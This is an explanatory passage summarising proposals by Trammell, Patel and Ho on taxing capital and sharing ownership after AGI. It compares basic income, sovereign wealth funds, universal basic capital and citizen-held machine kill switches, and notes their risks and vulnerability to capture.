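Trammell and Patel propose high, progressive taxes on capital, especially on large inheritances, rather than leaving the outcome to patient saving or violence. They think countries would have to coordinate these taxes because capital could otherwise leave. They also suggest requiring people to spend a minimum share of their wealth, which would stop the most patient savers' fortunes from outgrowing everyone else's. Mowshowitz objects that very rich people might no longer die, which would leave no inheritances to tax, and that forced spending could waste enormous resources.

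In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (June 2026), Trammell and Ho compare such proposals by how much control they give people over machines as well as over money. A universal basic income gives people cash, but they can influence companies only by voting for politicians. A sovereign wealth fund owns shares on the public's behalf, so the state can vote as a shareholder and still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives each citizen shares directly, possibly with votes. Under the proposal that gives people the most control, they would also get "kill switches" that let them shut down or destroy particular machines. Trammell and Ho compare this to a strike. They acknowledge that it could be extremely dangerous and use it mainly to illustrate the principle.

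A state might stop paying people once it no longer needed their work, which is the case for giving them more than cash. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too pessimistic, since rich countries already support many people who do not work, including the old and the disabled, but they understand why people might want a stronger guarantee. Citizens could use a basic income to buy shares, but many might save too little, and a large public fund might have access to better investments.

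Public ownership could also counteract growing foreign ownership. In a harsher scenario in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, AI companies can raise prices until their profits take a quarter of the country's output, and foreigners end up with about 80 percent of its capital. Taxing those profits brings the foreign share down to just over 40 percent. Putting the revenue in a public fund helps return ownership to the country's citizens.

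Some of these schemes would be more vulnerable than others to the shocks they are meant to replace. A sovereign fund concentrates votes, so plotters who captured the government would capture the fund too. Shares held by millions of citizens would be harder to take quietly, but their owners would still depend on courts and official registers. Kill switches would work without a court's help, but a thief or a hostile government could also use them.
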